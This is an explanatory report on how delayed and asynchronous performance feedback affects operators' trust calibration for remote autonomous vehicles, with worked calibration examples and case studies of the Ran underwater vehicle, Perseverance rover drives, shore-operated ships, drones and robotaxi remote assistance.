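# Delayed and Asynchronous Performance Feedback for Operators of Remote Autonomous Vehicles, and Its Effect on Trust Calibration

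## Remote operators, automation and calibrated trust

Remote autonomous vehicles, such as underwater survey craft, uncrewed ships, drones, planetary rovers and robotaxis, have no one at the controls on board and make many of their own decisions about how to move. Their operators work from a ship, a control room or another planet, and must repeatedly decide how much to leave to the vehicle. To decide well, they need a fair idea of how often it succeeds, but at a distance the evidence often arrives late, in batches, or never. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term *trust calibration* for how closely an operator's view of the automation matches what it can do.

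Anna Wåhlin's team at the University of Gothenburg worked under these conditions with Ran, a seven-metre underwater vehicle that it sent beneath Antarctic ice. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, the team programmed the route in advance and had no continuous contact with Ran under ice 200 to 500 metres thick. Ran navigated on its own back to open water, where the ship waited at a rendezvous point. The wait could be long even when Ran went only to the front of the ice, as in the 19-hour survey that Graham, Wåhlin and colleagues (2022) report in *Rapid retreat of Thwaites Glacier in the pre-satellite era*.

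The arrangement worked for years. In 2022 Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres over 27 days at Dotson Ice Shelf, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. *Swirls and scoops* (Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues, 2024) presents six maps of the underside of the ice from those dives, which reached up to 17 kilometres in. On the last planned dive of an expedition in early 2024, Ran did not appear at the rendezvous. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing, and the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme behind the expedition, says Ran probably lies deep under Dotson. The team had waited hours on every earlier dive to learn whether Ran would return, but this time it learned that the mission had failed without learning why. "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the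 ice," Wåhlin said.

### Direct control, supervisory control and remote assistance

In *direct control*, the operator continuously steers the vehicle or its arm, as when a pilot flies a tethered underwater vehicle with a joystick. The automation decides little, so what the pilot sees on the screen mostly results from the pilot's own commands.

In *supervisory control*, the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while the automation does the moment-to-moment work. Railway signalling is a well-studied example. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed British signallers who oversee an automatic route-setting system. The signallers seldom switch it off, but they often block or force individual decisions. Ran's team also supervised, but could do little monitoring or intervening during a dive. Distance imposes similar limits on space missions. In *Space Trusted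 Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out that a spacecraft must perceive, decide and act by itself when signal delays are long or when a planet or moon blocks the signal.

In *remote assistance*, the vehicle keeps control of its own motion and the operator responds to its requests or gives guidance. For example, a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van might request permission to cross the centre line. The operator mostly sees cases in which the vehicle requested help, which are an unrepresentative sample for judging how well it drives.

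One vehicle can pass through all of these modes in an afternoon, so its reliability has to be stated for a particular task. A drone may hold its course almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising what it flies over.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". An operator who could check everything, or who had nothing to lose, would not need trust.

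*Reliance* is the observable act of letting the automation do the task or following its advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance therefore doesn't always match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but use it anyway because other tasks need attention.

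The gap between trust and reliance also limits what researchers can measure. They can observe reliance, but Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust in automated vehicles* that nobody can observe trust directly, so studies mostly ask people to rate it. These ratings may not match how much people rely on the system. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs about an AI system, separates three ways for feedback to fail. The stated belief may not change, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change while reliance does not. An experiment that records only trust ratings would miss the third failure.

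Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for the two kinds of bad reliance on automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, or using the automation where the alternative would do better. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation that would do better than the alternative. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

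*Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes a form of disuse in underwater work. A vehicle does something unexpected, and the low-bandwidth acoustic link carries little or no explanation. The operators then trust the vehicle less and cut short a mission that was going fine. This account comes from engineers who build such systems, and it does not measure how often the problem occurs.

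A single bad outcome does not prove over-reliance. If a vehicle succeeds eight times in ten, the operator may have been right to send it every time, including the times it failed.

### Measuring calibration

Lee and See, drawing partly on Bonnie Muir's work of the 1980s, define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds capability *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of it *distrust*. But trust is an attitude, and it is not measured in the same units as a success rate, so a trust rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be judged too high or too low for a vehicle that succeeds 80% of the time.

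A narrower measure avoids the problem. Ask the operator for the probability that the next task will succeed, and subtract the actual success rate:

calibration error = stated probability − actual success rate

An operator who estimates a 90% chance of success for a vehicle that succeeds 70% of the time has an error of +20 percentage points. This error measures the belief that underlies trust. Leaving out the rest of the attitude is a real limitation, but the error has a clear meaning.

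The second term is the harder one to obtain. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, stresses that measuring calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs. His survey of 342 AI users had no such evidence, so it could record only whether people *thought* their trust was well matched. Remote operations often have little of it either. If a vehicle has completed 18 of 20 missions, the observed success rate is 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%, so an operator who estimates 75% could be too pessimistic or exactly right.

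An average can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose an operator predicts an 80% chance of success before every dive, and the vehicle succeeds on 95% of dives in open water and 65% of those under ice. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, even though the operator underestimates the vehicle by 15 percentage points in open water and overestimates it by 15 under ice. Calibration error therefore needs to be calculated separately for each kind of task. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and *specificity* for how closely it follows a particular function or moment.

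### When a wrong belief changes the decision

Whether a calibration error does harm depends on the operator's alternatives, such as manual control, a different vehicle or a human diver. The simplest rule is to rely on the automation when it is more likely to succeed than the alternative. The operator has to apply this rule using an estimate of the automation's success rate. An error in that estimate changes the decision only when the estimated and true rates fall on opposite sides of the alternative's success rate.

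Suppose the alternative succeeds 70% of the time, and the operator knows it:

| Operator's belief about the automation | Actual success rate | Calibration error | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | +20 points | Rely | Correct choice |
| 72% | 66% | +6 points | Rely | Over-reliance: 4 fewer successes per 100 tasks |
| 65% | 85% | −20 points | Use the alternative | Under-reliance: 15 fewer successes per 100 tasks |
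| 40% | 60% | −20 points | Use the alternative | Correct choice |

The loss from a wrong choice is the difference between the automation's true rate and the alternative's, whatever the size of the calibration error. This is why the 6-point error does harm even though the +20-point error does not, and why the two −20-point errors have quite different consequences. An error that is harmless for the current decision can become harmful if the alternative changes. If the alternative improves to 80%, for example, the operator in the first row, who still believes the automation's rate is 95%, starts to over-rely on it.

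Operators can also misjudge their own manual performance. Suppose an operator correctly estimates that the automation succeeds on 80% of tasks, but believes their own success rate by hand is 85% when it is actually 70%. This operator takes over and loses 10 successes per 100 tasks, even though the calibration error in their trust in the automation is zero. Lee and See review evidence that operators with high confidence in themselves and low trust in the system tend to favor manual control. In one experiment they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

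The rule also assumes that success is equally valuable, and failure equally bad, either way. For Ran, the only real alternative to a dive under the ice was often no dive. Let *V* be the value of a successful dive, *L* the harm from losing the vehicle, and zero the value of staying on deck. If *p* is the chance of success, sending the vehicle is worthwhile when *pV* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* is greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*). The vehicle therefore needs more than a 90% chance of success if losing it is nine times as bad as a successful dive is good, and more than 50% if the two are equal.

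The team's decision to dive is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it believed the vehicle was. Ran had cost 38 million Swedish kronor, but Wåhlin told the University of Gothenburg that she preferred losing it this way to letting it gather dust in a garage. Someone with that view of *L* will send out a vehicle that a more cautious owner would keep on deck, even if both think it equally reliable.

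### What "delay" can mean

People use the word for several things that need not go together.

*Transmission latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. It ranges from milliseconds on a good local link to many minutes for a rover on Mars.

*Outcome delay* is the time between an automated action and when the operator learns whether it succeeded. If someone has to visit the site to check what a drone reported, the outcome delay can be weeks even when the latency is a fraction of a second, and a faster link would barely shorten it.

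*Asynchronous feedback* is outcome feedback that arrives out of step with the operator's decisions, often as a batch. Suppose an operator orders one survey each day from Monday to Wednesday, and the vehicle returns on Thursday with all three logs. The operator makes the second and third decisions knowing no more about the vehicle than on Monday. If each result came back one day late instead, Monday's would arrive in time for Wednesday's decision. Underwater operators face latency, outcome delay and batching together. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) lists low bandwidth, delayed and missing measurements, and few chances to intervene. It describes operators studying some data in real time and the logs after recovering the vehicle.

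Sometimes the operator never learns the outcome, as when a mine-hunting vehicle classifies an object on the seabed as a rock and nobody checks. Ran's last dive is a partial case, because the team knows the result of the mission but not the results of the decisions the vehicle made along the way.

Lee and See observe that when trust is slow to follow changes in the automation, it also acts as a time delay and makes reliance unstable. An operator who has last night's results may still be acting on an opinion formed a month ago.

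### The evidence on outcome delay

No published experiment appears to vary outcome delay for operators of uncrewed vehicles while holding the vehicle's reliability fixed. The existing evidence comes from research on related questions.

Some of this work concerns uncrewed vehicles or their data. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) studied operators of a remote ground vehicle and found that a report from the robot before the task brought their trust closer to the robot's actual proficiency. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton had people search for underwater mines with an automated aid, and examined what happened when the aid's false alarm rate changed or when users learned what the rate was. Both studies address what operators know about the automation, but neither tests the effect of when they learn how it performed.

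Most of what researchers know about how trust changes comes from quick laboratory tasks. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an automated aid and rated their trust after every trial. A failure by the aid lowered trust more when the final outcome was also bad. Remote operators who don't learn the final outcome until the next day can't react to it right away, so their drop in trust may well be different, though this is an inference from the study's design rather than a finding.

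*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who received the correct answers adjusted their reliance on a chatbot's advice to its actual reliability. In final trials without feedback, the chatbot changed the minds of initially unsure people 89% of the time and of initially confident people 44% of the time. The participants were answering questions with an assistant in front of them, but the result makes it plausible that remote operators could calibrate well if they learned the outcomes. It does not show how much a delay of hours or days would impair their calibration.

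Field studies give reason for some caution in applying laboratory results to working operators. Balfe and colleagues note that most trust experiments use novices with little exposure to the system. They observed experienced signallers for 90 minutes each, and *understanding* the automation appeared to be the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory work had pointed to reliability and competence. Walker and colleagues describe a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. But those drivers felt every braking manoeuvre as it happened, and operators would get far less evidence from ten dives by a vehicle like Ran.

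A direct test would give two groups of operators the same vehicle and the same sequence of successes and failures, but show one group each result immediately and the other a day later. It would have to record operators' stated probabilities separately from their reliance, and include decisions close to the threshold, where a small difference in belief changes what the operator does.

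## How evidence about the vehicle's performance reaches the operator

In an experiment, the researchers choose when each operator sees a result. Outside the laboratory, the timing depends on what the vehicle's sensors detect, what its computer stores, how much data the link can carry and when someone is on shift to look at it. Some evidence arrives days late, and some is lost on board before anyone can request it.

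NASA's Perseverance rover is an unusually well-documented example of the whole path from vehicle to operator, because its engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California have published which data they discard and the order in which they read the rest.

### One wheel slip on Mars

When Perseverance drives itself, it checks for wheel slip about once per metre. It takes a pair of stereo images, works out from them how far it has moved, and compares that with how far its wheels have turned. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, a metre takes 24 seconds, so a long slide on sand produces only a few measurements.

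The onboard software then compares each number with a limit that the planners set before the drive. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from sol (Martian day) 548. The slip limit was 60%, the software measured 65.5%, and the rover stopped after 20 metres of a planned 200. At 55% slip, the rover would probably have driven on.

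The images are filtered more heavily. A 200-metre drive produces about 400 of them, totalling more than 250 megabytes, and the computer that processes them holds only the latest 540. Unless the rover copies images elsewhere first, the next long drive overwrites most of them. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the team usually copies every fifth pair of images, plus the last five pairs of most drives. Their paper covers a month in spring 2022 when the rover drove 5 kilometres. Partway through that month, limited storage forced the team to copy only every seventh pair. So between 14% and 20% of the pairs from the middle of a drive are kept. An analyst who notices something odd in the other data can request the missing images, if the rover still has them.

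The surviving data then wait for an orbiter to pass overhead. According to JPL, orbiters relay 99.9% of the rover's science data from the surface. These spacecraft are ageing. One of them, MAVEN, stopped communicating on 6 December 2025, and NASA reports that the others took over its relay work. The rover's data travel in order of priority, starting with fault messages and pictures of the stopping place. The detailed motion record, which would include measurements of the slip, usually reaches Earth in time for the next planning shift. Most of the sampled driving images, which would show the sand, come last.

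At the start of that shift, an analyst decides whether the rover is fit to drive again. The analyst first checks the rover's state at the end of the drive, looking for faults, wheels off the ground, and nearby hazards, and then checks how the drive went along the way, including slip. Rankin and colleagues have a good reason for this order, since trouble in the middle of a long drive rarely matters for the next one if the drive ended normally. But it means that in a busy shift the analyst may have little attention left for a slip that the rover got through.

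The person who plans the next drive often learns how the vehicle performed from the analysts' reports, which might mention a slip like this one in a single line or leave it out. Planning and assessment are separate jobs, and only about a fifth of the roughly 50 people on the robotics team were certified for more than one role.

On sol 548 the team also got a later check, a rear-camera photograph of the churned sand beside the smooth tracks the rover had left there four months earlier, when it slipped much less. The rover takes such pictures where a drive ends, so it normally takes none where it slips but keeps driving.

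### Mars rovers: reading yesterday's drive

Light takes 12.5 minutes to cover the average distance between Earth and Mars, 225 million kilometres. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives about 20 minutes, which matches the 362 million kilometres it quotes for the drives of December 2025. This travel time rules out steering by joystick, but it accounts for little of the outcome delay, most of which comes from the working day.

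The rover team plans a drive, sends it and reads the results at its next shift. It plans five days a week, so a Friday plan covers three Martian days, and the team may have three drives to judge at the next shift. The Martian day is also slightly longer than Earth's, so in some periods the results arrive after the planners have finished for the day. A team that waits to see each result can then command a drive only every other day.

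In 2022 the team worked around this by resending the previous day's commands with new waypoints added at the end. A counter stored on board let the rover resume at the leg it had reached. Perseverance drove 699.9 metres this way on sols 407 to 409, "with humans never knowing exactly what had happened on the previous sol". The analyst on shift had to clear the rover to drive using the results of an even earlier drive. This is a clear case of asynchronous feedback, which the team knowingly chose because waiting would have reduced the distance driven.

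Fault messages are also a poor guide to whether a drive went well. The software raises a fault whenever a drive reaches its time limit, which is how the planners want a self-steered drive to end. It also raises one when it finds no safe path, which the engineers call normal and helpful. Someone who counted fault messages would therefore think the rover performed much worse than it did. By Verma and colleagues' count, 148 of the 169 drives up to sol 562 finished successfully, 15 ended with unexpected faults, and the rest never started for reasons unrelated to driving. The rover thus succeeded in 91% of the drives it attempted.

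The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 gave operators a new thing to judge, which was a route planned by an AI model. Anthropic's Claude chose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data, and Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the AI as creating the route "without the input of human route planners". According to Anthropic, however, JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes before the commands were sent to Mars. Ground-level pictures that the model had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the human drivers divided the route there more finely. The team also ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

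The team therefore learned most of what it knew about the route's quality before the drives, from review and simulation. Afterwards it had the distances, the planned and actual tracks drawn over an orbital image, and the rover's own record. Two completed drives are weak evidence about the planner, because a planner that failed on a quarter of drives would still complete two in a row 56% of the time, and because the rover's own navigation can steer around obstacles between waypoints.

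The record contains more than whether the drive succeeded or failed, though. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* presents a replay of the second drive, with the wheel tracks in blue, the alternative paths the software evaluated in black, and a height map of the ground in white. Rover planners use such replays to see why the rover took one path over another. JPL also released a film of the same drive with a frame for about every 10 centimetres. The rover took only about one stereo pair per metre, so most of those frames must be computer reconstructions, and a viewer who mistakes the film for footage will think the rover recorded more than it did.

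A more recent change affects how often people check the rover's progress. Perseverance's position error grows as it drives, reaching as much as 35 metres on a long drive. On sol 385 it stopped because its position was too uncertain to guarantee that it would stay out of two forbidden zones beside craters. At the time, people on Earth had to locate it by matching its pictures to orbital maps, which could take a day or more. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover now does this itself in about two minutes, to within 25 centimetres, and first did so in regular operations on 2 February 2026. The rover can now drive much further between contacts with Earth, so each report is likely to cover more driving for planners to judge at once.

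### Underwater vehicles: a few bytes at a time

Radio fades within metres in seawater, so a submerged vehicle communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A message from 3 kilometres away takes 2 seconds to arrive, and a question and its answer take 4. The vehicle Ran went up to 17 kilometres under the ice, a distance that sound would take about 11 seconds to cover, if it got through at all.

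The link's low data rate limits feedback to the operator more than its delay does. Acoustic modems that work over kilometres typically carry between a hundred and a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than two hours to send, while a 32-byte status message takes about a quarter of a second. So the vehicle sends status messages that give its position, depth, heading, battery level, current mission step and perhaps an alarm.

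The position in those messages is an estimate. Satellite navigation doesn't work underwater, so the vehicle calculates its position from its speed and heading since the last known point, and the error grows with distance. If it drifts by 0.1% of the distance travelled, it is 20 metres out after 20 kilometres. The operator can't see this error on the screen because the vehicle steers by the same estimate that it transmits, so a vehicle 20 metres to the left of its survey line still appears on the line. The operator learns the error when the vehicle surfaces and gets a satellite fix, but only as a single figure for the whole dive.

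The sonar recordings, which are usually the point of the mission, stay on board until recovery. Operators can't find out until then whether neighbouring strips fail to overlap or a sensor failed early on. In a survey as long as Ran's 19-hour one at the ice front, a fault in the first hour would go unnoticed for another 18 hours, plus the time to recover the vehicle and download the data. The status messages sent during the survey give operators good evidence that the vehicle is running, but almost no evidence about the quality of the survey.

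Even with the recordings, operators may not be able to tell what an object on the seabed was, and many survey teams never go back to check. A vehicle in open water can surface during the mission to send more data by satellite, although this takes time away from the survey, but a vehicle under ice has to wait to send it.

People who might work with such vehicles want much more than this. Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 potential operators of a large autonomous underwater vehicle still in development. One said that an operator "must be able to assess the situation at all times". Another imagined the vehicle introducing itself each day with its plan, the weather and its reasons for expecting to succeed. The sample was small, and the interviewees were describing expectations of a future vehicle rather than experience with one. An acoustic link could deliver only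 part of what they asked for. The vehicle can send its plan over a cable before launch, but continuous updates on the situation have to fit within the acoustic modem's bandwidth.

### Ships run from shore: instruments in place of the bridge

A shore operator gets far more data than a team operating an underwater vehicle, and gets it almost live. A mobile network near the coast can deliver the data in tens of milliseconds. A link through a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 240 milliseconds.

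Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish remote control from remote supervision, the shipping versions of direct and supervisory control. In remote supervision, what the operator sees depends on the role. A backup operator follows the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a standby operator waits until the system requests help. The standby operator therefore starts watching the ship only when something has gone wrong, without having seen the uneventful hours before it.

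An operator on shore depends on instruments for evidence about the vessel's performance. An officer on the bridge can feel the hull slow in a swell and the deck lean in a turn, hear the engine change pitch, and look astern as easily as ahead. Researchers call this feel for the vessel *ship sense*, and an operator on shore loses most of it. Cameras, laser scanners, microphones and weather instruments replace some of it, but the operator has to look for the roll angle on a display, and a camera covers only the directions it is pointed in.

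Operators on shore lose some evidence about how well the automation is working. People on board can feel an autopilot working the rudder too hard or taking waves at a bad angle long before anything breaks. An operator on shore may see only a steady heading. This conclusion follows from what the sensors transmit, not from measurements of shore operators' trust.

The onboard computers also combine data from radar, cameras and other ships' broadcast position reports into a single symbol on a chart before the operator sees them. This makes the picture readable, but the symbol may not show that the radar and the camera disagreed about a small boat. The broadcast reports can also be several seconds old. A large ship under way typically sends one every 2 to 10 seconds, and at 20 knots it covers about 100 metres in 10 seconds.

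When a vehicle manoeuvres to avoid a collision, the delay before the operator learns the outcome depends mostly on how long the ships take to meet, rather than on the communications link. Two ships 6 nautical miles apart and closing at a combined 20 knots need 18 minutes to meet. Until then, the operator sees only a prediction of how close they will pass, and learns the actual distance afterwards. If the other ship's crew were worried and changed course without announcing it, the pass will look like a success for the automation.

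Operators may also have several ships to watch. The European research project MUNIN planned for one operator to monitor six. If the operator divided attention evenly, each ship would get 10 minutes an hour, and an 18-minute encounter would get 3 minutes. The operator would learn of most ordinary good performance from the absence of alarms.

### Drones beyond visual line of sight: a live picture and a better one on board

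A pilot who can see a drone notices it wobble in a gust and hears a motor strain. Beyond visual line of sight, the pilot has telemetry (readings such as height, speed and battery level) and usually video, sent over a direct radio link, a mobile network or a satellite. With a geostationary satellite, receiving a picture and sending back a command takes at least half a second in total, excluding processing time.

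The video loses much of its detail before it reaches the operator. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, so a drone sending it over a link of 5 million bits per second has to compress it by a factor of about 300. Compression software mostly discards detail that viewers rarely miss, but the purpose of an inspection flight may be to find fine detail, such as a hairline crack or a frayed wire. The full-resolution stills usually stay on a memory card until the drone lands.

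The operator of an inspection drone learns how well it flew sooner than how well it inspected. The operator can tell within seconds or minutes whether the drone held its course and landed safely, but can't tell whether it photographed every insulator on a power line in focus until someone opens the files, perhaps that evening. If the software flags a crack, the site visit to check it may be weeks away, and the operator may never hear of a crack that the software misses.

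When the link drops, the drone typically follows a preset rule, such as flying back to its launch point, and the operator's record has a gap. The onboard log fills the gap after landing if people can reach the drone. If the drone crashes at sea, the log is lost with it, much as whatever the underwater vehicle Ran recorded on its last dive is still under the ice. Operators of vehicles that store their data on board therefore tend to receive evidence of successes more reliably than evidence of the worst failures.

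### Robotaxis: a few seconds of somebody's trip

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026). Markey's staff followed up, and his office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The links are fast, though the companies did not all report the same statistic. May Mobility reported a typical latency of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds one way, and Zoox reported a worst case of 333. At Motional, data take 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the agent and 80 to travel back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

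Markey's office treats the spread as a safety concern, and it could be one for an agent looking at moving traffic, because a car at 30 miles per hour travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. For learning how well the car drives, though, a tenth of a second matters much less than what happens when the exchange ends.

When a Waymo car requests help, an agent from a general pool answers it in an exchange that takes seconds, then returns to the pool to help other cars rather than following that car through its trip. The car may reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves a "vast majority" of its requests by itself before an agent has answered. Whether the car took the advice, and whether that turned out well, may well become clear only after the agent has moved on. In a case recounted in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, an agent wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a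 school bus had no active signals, and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were out.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet covers more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for each hour that an agent is on duty. With exchanges this short, agents could be glimpsing every trip or only one in a hundred. The request rate would show how much of the driving they see, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its system performs, and that the rate per mile has fallen. Neither argument helps an outsider work out what agents base their opinion of the car on.

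The problems agents see also change as the software improves. According to Motional's letter, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and steering around things. An agent who formed an opinion of the car in 2022 based it mostly on a problem that now rarely comes up.

Other information arrives later, through reviews. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Waymo's team leads hold monthly coaching sessions and use a sample of logged events to find gaps in agents' knowledge. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. After a session, it keeps screen recordings and a log of the agent's proposals, but not the raw data streamed to the agent. These reviews mainly give feedback on the agent. Agents can learn from them that they answered wrongly,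 but they learn little about how often the car does well without them.

Information about crashes follows a separate route. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds, and a specialised US team handles the response. Information about the worst outcomes therefore arrives fastest, but it goes largely to people other than the agents who answer everyday requests.

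### The five systems compared

No operator of these systems appears to publish what share of outcomes its staff ever see. The entries in that column are estimates based on the routines above, except the robotaxi entry, which has to stay effectively blank.

| System | One-way latency | Outcome delay | Share of outcomes ever seen | Main proxy for performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | About 0.7 seconds per kilometre by sound; often no contact under ice | Hours to days for sonar data; weeks or longer for what an object really was | Nearly all returns to the ship; few individual classifications | Status messages and the vehicle's estimate of its own position |
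| Mars rover | 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions | Usually the next planning shift; up to three sols over a weekend | The end of nearly every drive; 14–20% of image pairs from the middle | Fault messages and pictures of the stopping place |
| Ship run from shore | Tens of milliseconds near the coast; at least 240 by geostationary satellite | Minutes for an avoidance manoeuvre | Most manoeuvres of a ship under close watch; fewer with several ships | Combined chart display, predicted passing distance, absence of alarms |
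| Drone beyond visual line of sight | Similar to ships | Seconds to minutes for the flight; hours to weeks for inspection results | Nearly all landings; few of the defects it missed | Telemetry and compressed video |
| Robotaxi with remote assistance | 80 to 300 milliseconds in typical figures; 500 at worst | Seconds if the agent is still connected; up to weeks through reviews | Unknown, because companies withhold request rates | The car's request and a few seconds of its sensor data |

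## Delays of seconds or less during remote driving and manipulation

A quarter-second delay matters to a remote driver, who judges each command by watching what the vehicle does next. It matters much less on the link to a robotaxi that drives itself, where it hardly changes when anyone learns how the trip went.

In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover on lunar terrain with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum the distance to the Moon allows. Without delay, an operator can hold down the turn key until the rover points the right way, then let go. With the delay, by the time the picture looks right, the operator has already sent 2.56 seconds of extra turn commands. At the rover's top turning speed of 17 degrees per second, it overshoots by 44 degrees. Turning back the same way causes the same error in the other direction.

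### Move and wait

Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied this problem at MIT in the early 1960s, when some engineers thought delay might make remote handling impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people on a simple task and found that, under certain circumstances, completion time with delay could be predicted from measurements made without it. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, did the same for complex tasks and described the *move and wait* habit that makes the prediction possible. Most operators spontaneously make a movement they can finish without looking, stop until the picture catches up, and then make the next one.

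Each of these movements costs one wait, so a simple version of the prediction is:

completion time = time without delay + number of waits × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

Operators in Cardinaels and colleagues' experiment typically paused for about 3.2 seconds when they had only the delayed video, which implies a reaction time of roughly 0.6 seconds.

The formula fits older data fairly well. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had three people, including himself, use a simulated gripper to put a block into a hole. They averaged 85 seconds with no delay, and 122, 180 and 259 seconds with delays of 3.2, 8 and 12.8 seconds. Assuming the same 0.6-second reaction time, the added time equals about 10, 11 and 13 waits. It grows roughly in proportion to the delay, with a few extra waits at the longest delay.

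Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, used a real arm that copied the operator's hand movements, rather than a simplified device. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running one video tape through two recorders. He didn't tell his three operators how to cope with the delay, and all of them moved, then waited to see the result before moving again. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but they overshot less with practice. Delay slowed precise work the most, because operators had to wait after every small adjustment when placing an object.

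Move-and-wait works if the scene stays still during the wait. A remote driver in traffic can't stop after every turn of the wheel, so they have to steer using a picture that is already outdated.

### Learning how the vehicle responds

Operators learn how a vehicle behaves by pairing each command with its result. An operator who makes one movement every 2 seconds would see 30 of these pairs a minute without delay, but only 11 or 12 with a 3.2-second wait after each movement. An operator who doesn't wait would see more, but will have sent another command or two by the time each result appears, and can easily match the result to the wrong command.

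Cardinaels and colleagues make a similar argument, and they tested three ways of helping. Their 24 participants, all new to remote driving, drove the rover once with the delayed video alone and once with each of three additions:

- a timeline that showed when each key press would take effect;
- a line on the ground that showed where the commands already sent would take the rover;
- the same forecast drawn as a widening cone, to allow for slipping wheels and rough ground.

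The line helped most. With it, the median time fell from 210 seconds to 135, the median number of long pauses from five to one, and the average rating of mental demand from 13.2 to 7.3 on a 20-point scale. The cone made the task feel easier but did not reliably make it faster. These drivers mainly needed to know where the rover would end up. The timeline showed them exactly when a command would take effect, but it had no measurable benefit.

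Some drivers had tried to work this out in their heads. One imagined a "ghost car" running ahead of the picture. Another felt they had mastered the delay, then suddenly got stuck. The line on the ground made this mental work unnecessary, which probably explains much of its benefit. But the experiment did not track how quickly people learned, so the claim that delay slows learning rests on the argument about pairs and on what the drivers reported.

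The line also assumed perfect grip. When the rover slid, it missed the forecast position, and a driver could blame the rover, the forecast or loose ground.

McCandlish pointed out that this delay differs from the kind psychologists usually study. In a typical learning experiment, people see what they did at once and wait only to find out whether it was right, whereas his operators had to wait to see what they had done.

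### What drivers blame for a sluggish response

A remote driver who presses the brake can observe only one interval, between pressing the pedal and seeing the car slow down:

visible lag = outgoing link + vehicle's response + returning link

A remote driver sees the same 500-millisecond delay whether the car takes 300 milliseconds to respond and the link adds 200, or the car takes 100 and the link adds 400. The driver needs time stamps from the vehicle to tell the two cases apart.

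Black's operators had a similar problem. They could not feel what the arm was touching and sometimes pressed its jaws so hard against the table that it could not move sideways. Some moved and waited several times before correcting this.

In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) asked drivers what had affected them. In three simulator experiments, 114 people drove through a town and open country, past hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The researchers changed the latency between laps. They told 26 drivers the exact latency and did not tell the other 88 that it had changed. The fairest comparison is in the third experiment, in which 26 informed and 26 uninformed drivers did the same laps at latencies of 74, 189 and 289 milliseconds.

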